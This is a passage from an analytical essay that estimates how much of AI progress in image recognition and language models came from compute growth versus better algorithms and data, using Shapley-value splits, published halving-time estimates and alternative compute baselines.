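The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by trying every order and taking the average. The following example is not in the paper, but it uses the published coefficients. Imagine a network from 2015 trained with 20 times AlexNet's compute on the same dataset. The formula gives four predictions:

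| Year | Compute | C | D | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 × AlexNet | 0.889 | 1.783 | 60.7% |
| 2012 | 20 × AlexNet | 1.350 | 1.783 | 68.0% |
| 2015 | 1 × AlexNet | 1.366 | 1.840 | 68.8% |
| 2015 | 20 × AlexNet | 1.827 | 1.840 | 74.3% |

Accuracy rises by 13.7 points in all. Each order of adding the two causes divides those points differently:

| Order | Points from compute | Points from algorithms |
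|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then algorithms | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Algorithms first, then compute | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Share of the gain | 47% | 53% |

Compute accounts for 53 percent of the gain if it is counted first and 41 percent if it is counted second, for an average of 47 percent. With three causes, the same method averages over six orders.

An even split makes sense here, because with these coefficients three years of better algorithms add as much to C as 22 times more compute. But the split depends on coefficients that are uncertain. With everything else unchanged, compute would account for 80 percent of the gain if the year coefficient were at the bottom of its interval (0.028) and 40 percent if it were at the top (0.212). This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, since the coefficients tend to move together when the data change, but a figure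 like 47 percent is still very imprecise.

Erdil and Besiroglu did the same calculation for 11 pairs of real networks. Compute accounted for roughly 30 to 55 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 25 to 70 percent. Larger datasets accounted for 12 to 28 percent in the pairs where the dataset grew. These ranges cover only the variation between pairs and leave out the uncertainty in the coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute have been about equally important in image recognition.

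Most of the progress credited to algorithms comes from methods that make better use of compute, which contributed between 4 and 11 times as much as methods that make better use of data.

A small experiment supports the view that algorithms matter on their own. The researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 digit-recognition network and cut its error rate by more than half without extra data or compute. But a small Transformer that used the same compute performed poorly in its place. Some newer methods seem to help only at larger scale.

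### The same question for language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this approach to text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−3, or about 1 in 20.

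They gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 231 had all the information they needed. Their formula extends a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of a model and its dataset:

Loss = E + A / (effective weights)^α + B / (effective data)^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. Effective weights are the actual number of weights multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows exponentially with time, and effective data works the same way. Training compute is about 6 × weights × tokens, so the two efficiency gains multiply, and the overall halving time T follows from the separate ones:

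1/T = 1/T(weights) + 1/T(data)

If efficiency doubled every 24 months for weights and every 13 months for data, for example, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8.4 months. Ho and colleagues found this overall rate, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried around 90 versions of the formula, testing each on results not used to fit it, and the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6). The preferred version leaves out E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data, but this made little difference to the halving time.

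Ho and colleagues extrapolate from the ten best versions to estimate that better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. Over such a long period, small changes in the rate make a large difference to the total. If the compute needed halved every 8.4 months instead of every 7.8, the total would be about 11,000-fold, and the ends of the 8.4-month estimate's interval would give totals of about 230-fold and 34-million-fold. Ho and colleagues also note that no pair of models in their data shows a saving anywhere near 22,000-fold.

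Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which accounts for 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, or 58 percent. Ho and colleagues describe this share as slightly under two-thirds.

Their Shapley calculation gives scale a larger role. Across 12 pairs of models, scaling accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and algorithms for the rest. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for images, because "scaling" here includes larger datasets, which Erdil and Besiroglu counted separately. But even with data and compute combined, scaling accounted for only about 30 to 75 percent of the improvement in their image networks.

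Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about two years of progress at the usual rate, or a fifth of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale.

They also checked whether algorithmic progress had sped up, by comparing the rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was always faster in the later period, but much faster only when the split was at 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, although their data could easily miss a modest one.

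### Could the fit be giving credit to the wrong cause?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute and algorithms improved together, so it is hard to separate their effects with a statistical fit. They also assume in their formula that every laboratory uses the same algorithms in a given year, but some laboratories are clearly ahead of others.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines how these estimates are affected if a laboratory's choice of scale depends on how good its algorithms are. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes to data some gains that came from algorithms, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use less data, perhaps because they can lead the field without more, the estimate is too high.

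Whitfill simulated this using the dates and dataset sizes from the language-model study. With true progress set at 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously because they depend on how much laboratories differ.

The real bias may make progress look too fast. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β, which measures how much additional data helps, is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is the effect of time divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for many other reasons.

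A correction that large seems implausible for the overall rate. It would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to 76 months, a gain of only about 12 percent a year. Direct retraining experiments, which don't have this bias, have found much faster progress.

### What experiments find

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training models with and without particular improvements. The measured and extrapolated effects combined to give a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, untested techniques or errors in the extrapolation. The researchers attribute 88 percent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as compute grows, so it is hard to call that part purely algorithmic.

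The experiments also show why analysts can't just multiply published compute savings together. Multiplying the separate effects of the improvements predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older type of network, but a model that combined them achieved only a 7.9-fold saving. Techniques often fix the same weakness, so adding one helps less when a model already has another.

Ho and colleagues could not distinguish better data from better algorithms, so their "algorithmic" gain includes both. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two for the years 2019 to 2025. They picked a public model design and a public text collection for each year, trained many combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic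 scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined reduction.

Here too the savings don't simply multiply. The product of 12 and 3.7 is 44, but Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They give several reasons why their rate is lower than that of Ho and colleagues, including the small scale of the experiments and the choice of tests. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for mediocre text. Some model improvements are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

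Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

### What benchmark scores imply

Experiments suggest slower progress than Ho and colleagues found, while studies based on recent benchmark scores suggest faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score for each model and relates it to training compute:

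Capability = k × ln(compute) + b

k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes within the same generation of Llama, Meta's family of open models, gave estimates of k that don't mix in algorithmic progress, and these averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

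The result depends almost entirely on k, and three generations of Llama are little evidence for estimating it. Using Llama 2 alone gives a yearly saving of 4-fold (interval 1 to 10), while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold (7 to 50). Compute seems to have improved capability less within the Llama 3.1 generation, so the calculation attributes more of the overall improvement to algorithms. The researchers could not explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less.

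Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a combined benchmark score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implies that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold.

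These are rates for catching up with results that someone else has already achieved, which is often easier than achieving them first. For example, a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Catch-up rates are therefore a poor guide to how much algorithms have contributed at the frontier.

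Prices provide another estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. It then compared only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this is close to the estimate of Ho and colleagues and to a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price data measure the cost of running models, while the other two figures concern the cost of training them.

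### How the answer has moved

Anson Ho himself has become less certain of the 2024 result. His overview for Epoch AI reports a refit with updated data that gives 3-fold a year with an interval of 1.5 to 64, compared with the equivalent of 1.8 to 6.3 originally. His best guess for all of training, including post-training, is now 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The 2024 study left out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. He also gives a reason to doubt so high a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs, yet 10-fold a year would make the newer one about a million times more efficient. He suspects that better data and methods that work best at large scale explain much of the difference.

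To see what these rates mean for the division of credit, suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models since 2020. Compute's share of the growth in effective compute is then:

Share = ln(5) / (ln(5) + ln(yearly gain from algorithms))

| Source of the rate | Evidence | Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
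| Patel and Han | Small training experiments, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 times | 78% |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments extrapolated to larger scale, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues | Formula fitted to 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 62% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6 times | 47% |
| Anson Ho | Personal best guess, February 2026 | 10 times | 41% |
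| Scher | Catching up with earlier results, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 28% to 37% |

The shares are only roughly comparable because the estimates cover different periods. Compute's share ranges from under a third to over three-quarters, and nearly all the disagreement is about algorithms, since the growth of compute is known much more precisely. The first five rows are more relevant to the frontier than the catch-up rates are, and in those rows compute's share is between 40 and 80 percent.

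The rate may also have changed recently. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text before post-training in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI's training compute kept growing at its usual pace, better algorithms or data must have caused most of the acceleration. A sudden jump in compute could also have contributed, so estimating how much each factor contributed would require each model's training compute as well as its loss.

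## How much of the progress the faster growth explains

Laboratories would have trained larger models after 2010 even if the growth rate had never changed, because chips kept improving. Estimates of how much progress came from compute usually include this growth. The change in growth rate accounts only for the additional compute, so its effect should be measured against a scenario in which training compute kept doubling every 21.3 months.

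Training compute has doubled 2.1 times a year since 2010. Under the old trend it would have doubled about 0.56 times a year, so the speedup accounts for the other 73 percent of the growth, measured in doublings. If algorithms would have improved at the same pace either way, the speedup explains at most 73 percent of progress, and less the more algorithms contributed.

### A calculation for image recognition

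Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to ImageNet results that lets us include algorithms in the comparison. Its main term, C, rises by 0.154 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute and by 0.159 for each year of improvement in algorithms. The calculation below uses their coefficients but is not one of their results, because they did not examine what would have happened without the break.

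At a doubling every 5.7 months, compute adds this much to C each year:

(12 / 5.7) × ln(2) × 0.154 = 0.225

At a doubling every 21.3 months, it adds only 0.060. The same steps work for OpenAI's doubling times of 24 and 3.4 months:

| Yearly addition to C | Rates from Sevilla and colleagues | Rates from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth at the old rate | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Compute growth beyond the old rate | 0.165 | 0.323 |
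| Better algorithms | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Share due to all compute growth | 59% | 70% |
| Share due to the break | 43% | 60% |

The first column is more reliable, because OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time describes the largest training runs up to 2018 and depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, while the coefficients come from image networks of all sizes. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 6.0 months for vision models alone. At that rate, the faster growth would explain 41 percent of the progress.

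Without the break, C would have risen by 0.219 a year instead of 0.384. Starting from AlexNet's level at the beginning of 2012, it would have reached only its actual autumn 2017 level by 2022, and would not have reached its actual 2022 level until the middle of 2029.

These estimates are uncertain because the coefficients are uncertain. The share of the rise in C that the break explains depends on the coefficients only through their ratio, which also sets the halving time. The interval for the halving time runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, and the break explains 28 percent of the rise at the short end and 60 percent at the long end. That range excludes any error in the growth rates of compute, which depend on the years an analyst chooses.

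### A share of C is not a share of accuracy

Anyone who wants to know how much worse image recognition would have been in 2022 needs one more step, and the answer is surprising. With AlexNet's dataset throughout, the formula predicts these accuracies:

| Case | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet's compute | 60.7% |
| 2022, compute growing at the old rate | 83.9% |
| 2022, compute growing at the faster rate | 87.0% |

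Removing the break reduces the 26.4-point gain by only 3.1 points, or 12 percent. The effect is small because the dataset imposes a ceiling, which the formula puts at 87.8 percent by 2022. The 2022 results with and without the break are both close to that ceiling, so the extra compute could add little.

The 12 percent measures how much accuracy would have been lost without the break if everything else had stayed the same. The Shapley method instead divides credit for the gain in accuracy, giving 39 percent to the break, 16 percent to compute growth at the old rate and 45 percent to algorithms. Both figures for the break are valid, but people quote shares of progress without saying which kind they mean, and here the two differ by a factor of three.

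Holding the dataset fixed is also the least realistic part of the exercise. A thousand times more images would raise the ceiling to 91.7 percent. Training on them takes more operations, so slower compute growth would probably have reduced the gain from data too. Data may matter even more for text, judging by Patel and Han's experiments.

ImageNet is one benchmark, and a fairly old one. The formula also assumes that algorithms contribute the same 0.159 every year.

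For language models, the equivalent calculation uses effective compute directly. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, about 76 percent of that growth is beyond the old trend. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms add a 2.7-fold gain each year, and with that figure the break accounts for 47 percent of the growth in effective compute. The lowest and highest of the other estimates of algorithmic gains at the frontier (1.57-fold and 10-fold a year) give 59 and 31 percent. The image result of 43 percent falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this is weak confirmation.

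### Algorithms that need scale

The comparison so far assumes that algorithms would have improved at the same rate without the faster growth in compute. This may overstate how much progress would have happened without it. Some methods work better at any scale, but others help only when there is enough compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu explain the problem with an analogy from computer science. One procedure takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the task, but needs many steps for each item. Another takes steps proportional to the square of the size, but needs fewer than the first on small tasks. Somebody with a slow computer should choose the second, even though the first is much faster on large tasks. They measured each network at the size its developers used, so their 0.159 a year includes gains that might never have appeared on smaller budgets.

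Hans Gundlach and his colleagues tested this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained three families of small networks, the largest with 29 million weights:

- LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward
- "Retro" Transformers, with four later improvements undone, including changes to how the network tracks word order and how training steps shrink
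- modern Transformers.

They tuned the step size separately for each family, then fitted a curve of loss against compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target of 4.4. The two kinds of Transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the later improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

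Extending the curves gives the modern Transformer an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. The second change whose benefit grows with scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text. Influential advice from 2020 favored larger networks too heavily, and a correction in 2022 gave another 3.7-fold gain by 2023. All other changes together gave a 2.6-fold gain.

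The total gain of about 3,360-fold therefore applies only to someone with a 2023 compute budget, which the researchers put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that the same years of research might have produced only a 20-fold gain. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have produced a larger gain over ten years.

These two totals allow a rough estimate of what slower compute growth would have cost in algorithms. This is another calculation that the researchers did not make:

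1. Working backwards from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at the 4.1-fold yearly growth they use gives 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP in 2012.
2. Eleven years at the old rate would have multiplied that by 73, to 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023.
3. A straight line on logarithmic axes between the two totals gives an algorithmic gain of about 56-fold at that budget.

On a logarithmic scale, 56-fold is half of 3,360-fold. Without the faster compute growth, half the algorithmic progress would therefore also be lost, which raises the break's share of the growth in effective compute from 47 to 66 percent. If half of the algorithmic term in the image calculation also depended on scale, the break's share there would rise from 43 to 64 percent.

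These numbers are very uncertain because they are extrapolated very far, from networks of 29 million weights to a budget of 10^22 FLOP, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve grows with every order of magnitude. The researchers also concede that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, while the field spent years learning to scale Transformers.

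Their work also shows that measured algorithmic progress can depend on the baseline. In one example, a series of ever larger models all use the same modern design. Compared with LSTMs, the series seems to gain about 63 percent a year in efficiency, because the design's advantage over LSTMs grows with model size. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the models are always twice as efficient, so the yearly progress is zero. An analyst who uses the LSTM baseline will therefore count growth in compute as algorithmic progress, even though the design hasn't changed.

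### Would researchers have found other methods?

There is a good reply to all this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large scale, and they show how much could hang on it with a deliberately extreme formula:

Capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of algorithms, T is training compute, and min takes the smaller of the two. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T also grows. If the real world worked like this, removing the extra compute would also remove most of the value of later research.

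Researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. A researcher with a fixed budget has no reason to look for a method that helps only at a thousand times the scale, and couldn't test whether it worked. If compute had grown slowly, the same people might have looked for ways to get more from small training runs, as some academic laboratories do now. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever the scarce resource makes valuable.

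If that is right, the figures of 64 and 66 percent are too high, because they are calculated as if researchers had found the same methods but run them on smaller machines. Cunningham and colleagues offer this argument as a possibility and have no data on how productive the redirected research would have been.

One result from image recognition slightly supports their view. Between AlexNet and the 2015 network ResNet-50, Erdil and Besiroglu credit methods that save compute with about 11 times as much improvement as methods that save data. Between AlexNet and the much later and larger ViT-e, the ratio was about 7. They think this fits the idea that saving compute became less important once budgets were growing so fast. By the same reasoning, it would have stayed important if budgets had grown slowly. But the difference between two ratios from one fitted formula is weak evidence.

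But experiments also need compute, and slower growth would presumably have left researchers with less of it. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck on research, and they report that attempts to estimate how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments have been inconclusive. A field that progressed more slowly might also have attracted less money and fewer people. Redirecting effort could have replaced some of the missing methods, but it's hard to believe that it would have replaced them all without any loss.

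### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy ran a small test of methods from before and after the break. He rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits, using fewer than 10,000 weights and 7,291 training images. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits. He then improved it with techniques from the 33 years after 1989.

| Version | Passes through the training data | Mistakes |
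|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| New error measure | 23 | 87 |
| Also a modern training algorithm | 23 | 72 |
| Also shifting images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Also dropout and a simpler response for each unit | 80 | 32 |

Mistakes fell by about 60 percent with the original images. The final version took more compute to train because it went through the data about three and a half times as often. Erdil and Besiroglu's description of the improvement as needing no extra compute is therefore true only of using the finished network. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did not help the original network much, so the new techniques account for most of the improvement, but they needed the longer training to work.

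That is still a modest requirement. At the old growth rate, training compute would have risen three and a half times in a little over three years, so a laboratory in 1992 could have had enough compute to train the improved version. Some later methods clearly work with far less compute than was used after growth sped up.

The rerun shows what a 1989 laboratory could have done if it already knew these techniques, but not how long it would have taken to discover them. Researchers developed several of them while working on much larger networks, and dropout appeared in 2012 in a paper that included ImageNet experiments.

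Small scale also limited Karpathy's progress. Besides the failure of his small Transformer, he noted that several well-known modern techniques become relevant only in much larger models. After the steps above, he had little success with further ideas and expected that more progress would need a bigger network. Training on about seven times as many images, with the original methods and more passes, cut the mistakes to 54. Using the modern methods on the larger dataset cut them to 24.

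This one small network supports the view that some but not all of the algorithmic progress since 1989 would have been usable at the old rate of compute growth.

### Faster progress since 2024

Since 2024, measured progress has sped up, while the reported growth of training compute has not. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI still reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year.

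Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and compared how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. It found acceleration on three measures: the capability index, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and a combined score for mathematics. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

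The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures, which did accelerate, lean towards programming and mathematics. These subjects suit reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

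A trend for the whole frontier can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread running since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models account for the 2024 acceleration. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, about two, but only in late 2025. If both changes came from learning to use reinforcement learning at scale, each company sped up once, at different times, and the industry's trend partly reflects which of them was ahead.

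A change in training methods apparently doubled the pace of progress on some measures within a few months, which is a problem for any calculation that assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress. The rate of 0.159 a year for image networks is an average, so there could have been similar bursts after 2012 that it doesn't show.

Compute may still have contributed, however. Reasoning models use more operations for each answer, and training compute doesn't include those. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, or about 17 months of growth at fivefold a year, but made answers much more expensive. Companies also use models in their own research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models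 had grown 100-fold in six months.

The fivefold figure is less certain for these years. It is a single rate for the whole period since 2020, and Cunningham and colleagues say that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce and that companies have published little about how reinforcement learning scales. A moderate acceleration in total training compute since 2024 could therefore have gone unnoticed.

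Outsiders also cannot easily work out how much of the 14 points came from compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 index points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At that slope, fivefold yearly growth would add 10.5 points a year, which is more than models without reasoning gained from all causes. Probably either the slope is too steep, because models with more compute also tend to use newer methods, or the compute of the leading models grew less than fivefold a year.

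Pre-training loss avoids the problem of choosing benchmarks, but it does not capture most of what changed in 2024. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are points on Epoch AI's index, the gap equals more than three and a half years of progress at the rate for models without reasoning.

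The loss of OpenAI's models began falling faster in about February 2026, by a factor of seven according to Cotra and Denain. That was well over a year after the capability index sped up, so the two measures seem to reflect different changes.

Compute may explain more of the later change than of the earlier one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and quickly used chips it already had. If so, a steady industry-wide trend would hide a pause and then a burst of compute at one company. gw presents this as the leading explanation, but not as an established fact. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the training compute and losses of the 13 models.

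## How the start date changes the estimates

The earlier estimate that the break accounts for about 43 percent of progress in image recognition depends only on growth rates, which are nearly the same whether the start date is 2010 or 2012. Estimating how much compute laboratories would have used without the break also requires a starting amount, so that estimate depends heavily on the start date.

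### Two baselines 800 times apart

The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the slow period ends at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP at the start of 2010. Twelve more years at the old rate bring 144 / 21.3 = 6.8 doublings, so compute grows 108-fold:

2 × 10^14 × 108 = 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP in 2022

That estimate is less than a twentieth of the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012. Starting from AlexNet in September 2012 and applying the old growth rate gives 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about 800 times as much. This ratio stays constant over time because both baselines grow at the same rate.

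| Starting point | FLOP at the start | FLOP in 2022 at the old rate | Actual 2022 trend as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trend line, models up to 2009 | 2 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 2.8 million |
| Slow trend line, models up to 2011 | 3 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^17 | 290,000 |
| Fast trend line in September 2012 | 5.6 × 10^16 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 28,000 |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3,400 |

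The last column divides 6 × 10^22 FLOP, where the fast trend line ends, by each baseline. The second row uses its own doubling time of 19.6 months. Depending on the start date, the break multiplied the compute of a typical 2022 model by between 3,400 and 2.8 million. Uncertainty about the old growth rate matters less. Varying the old doubling time across its whole interval, from 16.2 to 31.3 months, moves the first baseline between about 5 × 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, a factor of 20.

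The factor of 800 is how far AlexNet was above the slow trend line at its release, and it is roughly the product of three smaller factors. The fast line starts about 5 times above the end of the slow one, almost three years of faster growth multiply the gap by 19, and AlexNet was about 8 times above the fast line. A baseline that starts from AlexNet includes all three factors in its estimate of compute without the break. The factor of 19 clearly should be excluded, because it comes from the faster growth that the baseline is meant to leave out. It is less clear whether the factor of 5 should be, because it could come from a poor fit of the slow line.

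The starting point also changes how much of the gain in accuracy the break seems to explain. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, taking out the break removes only 12 percent of the decade's gain in ImageNet accuracy if the calculation starts from AlexNet. If it starts from the slow trend line, accuracy in 2022 is 77.4 percent, a loss of 9.6 points, or 36 percent of the gain.

Even 36 percent may be too low. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their formula may fail far from the data they fitted, and it does seem to overestimate the accuracy of small training runs. In 2019, EfficientNet matched AlexNet's accuracy of about 63 percent with 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, but the formula predicts about 70 percent for a network of that date and size.

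### Starting from an exceptional model

People start from AlexNet because it was exceptional, and a model chosen for that reason will usually lie above the trend. Growth measured from it to a typical later model therefore looks too slow. Compute doubled every 6.6 months from AlexNet to the end of the fast trend line, but every 5.6 months from the line's own value in September 2012 to the same end point. The whole difference arises because AlexNet used eight times as much compute as the typical model of its time.

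Starting from a model trained with unusually high compute lengthens the estimated doubling time. Ending on one shortens it, which is why measuring from AlexNet to Grok 4 gives a doubling time of 5.1 months. The two errors can cancel, but they may not.

Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers tend to dominate such trends. Their own fit for 2016 to 2022 depends on whether it includes two systems near the start of the series, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. With them, the fitted line starts at 4 × 10^21 FLOP and compute doubles every 8.5 months. Without them, the line starts at 10^21 FLOP and compute doubles every 7.5 months. Both lines end at 10^24 FLOP.

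Starting from AlexNet is easier to justify for frontier models, since AlexNet was near the top of its field, but a frontier baseline can also start before the break. The line through the record-setting models of the slow period ends at 3 × 10^14 FLOP, hardly above the line for typical models. Extending it to 2022 gives about 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP, which is only twice the baseline for typical models and a tenth of AlexNet's compute. The line is based on just ten records and could be well off, but an error of a few hundredfold seems unlikely.

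### Credit between different pairs of models

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated Shapley shares for 11 pairs of image networks, so their results show how the shares change with the start or end date. The version of ResNeXt-101 here was trained on no more data than AlexNet. BiT-L and ViT-e are later networks trained on larger datasets.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
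| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

With ViT-e as the end point, moving the start from AlexNet to ResNet-50 lowers compute's share of the gain only from 44 to 41 percent. Algorithms' share falls from 42 to 34 percent, and data's share rises to make up the difference. Moving the end point changes compute's share more. Compute accounts for 35 percent of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 47 percent of the gain from AlexNet to BiT-L.

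Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. This has more to do with which networks they compared. It can't reflect faster algorithmic progress early on, because their formula assumes a constant pace. The shares for the first pair imply that ResNet-50 used only about 6 times as much compute as AlexNet, while three years of growth at the average rate would have meant about 80 times as much. When compute follows the average trend, it accounts for 59 percent of the improvement under the same coefficients.

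Averaging the shares for two short periods also doesn't give the share for the whole period. ResNet-50's accuracy is almost exactly halfway between those of AlexNet and ViT-e, about 13.8 points from each. (The paper lists 23.7 points for the first half, but its other rows imply 13.8.) Averaging the two halves attributes about 50 percent of the total gain to algorithms, while comparing AlexNet directly with ViT-e attributes 42 percent to them. The Shapley method averages over hypothetical combinations, such as 2012 methods with ViT-e's compute, and splitting the period removes the most extreme ones.

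Measuring accuracy in log-odds, which stretches the scale near 100 percent, changes these shares by no more than about three percentage points. A bigger limitation is that every comparison begins at or after AlexNet. The 11 pairs show how compute's share changes within the period of fast growth, but they include no years of slow growth, so they can't show whether compute accounted for a smaller share before the break.

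### The return to research effort

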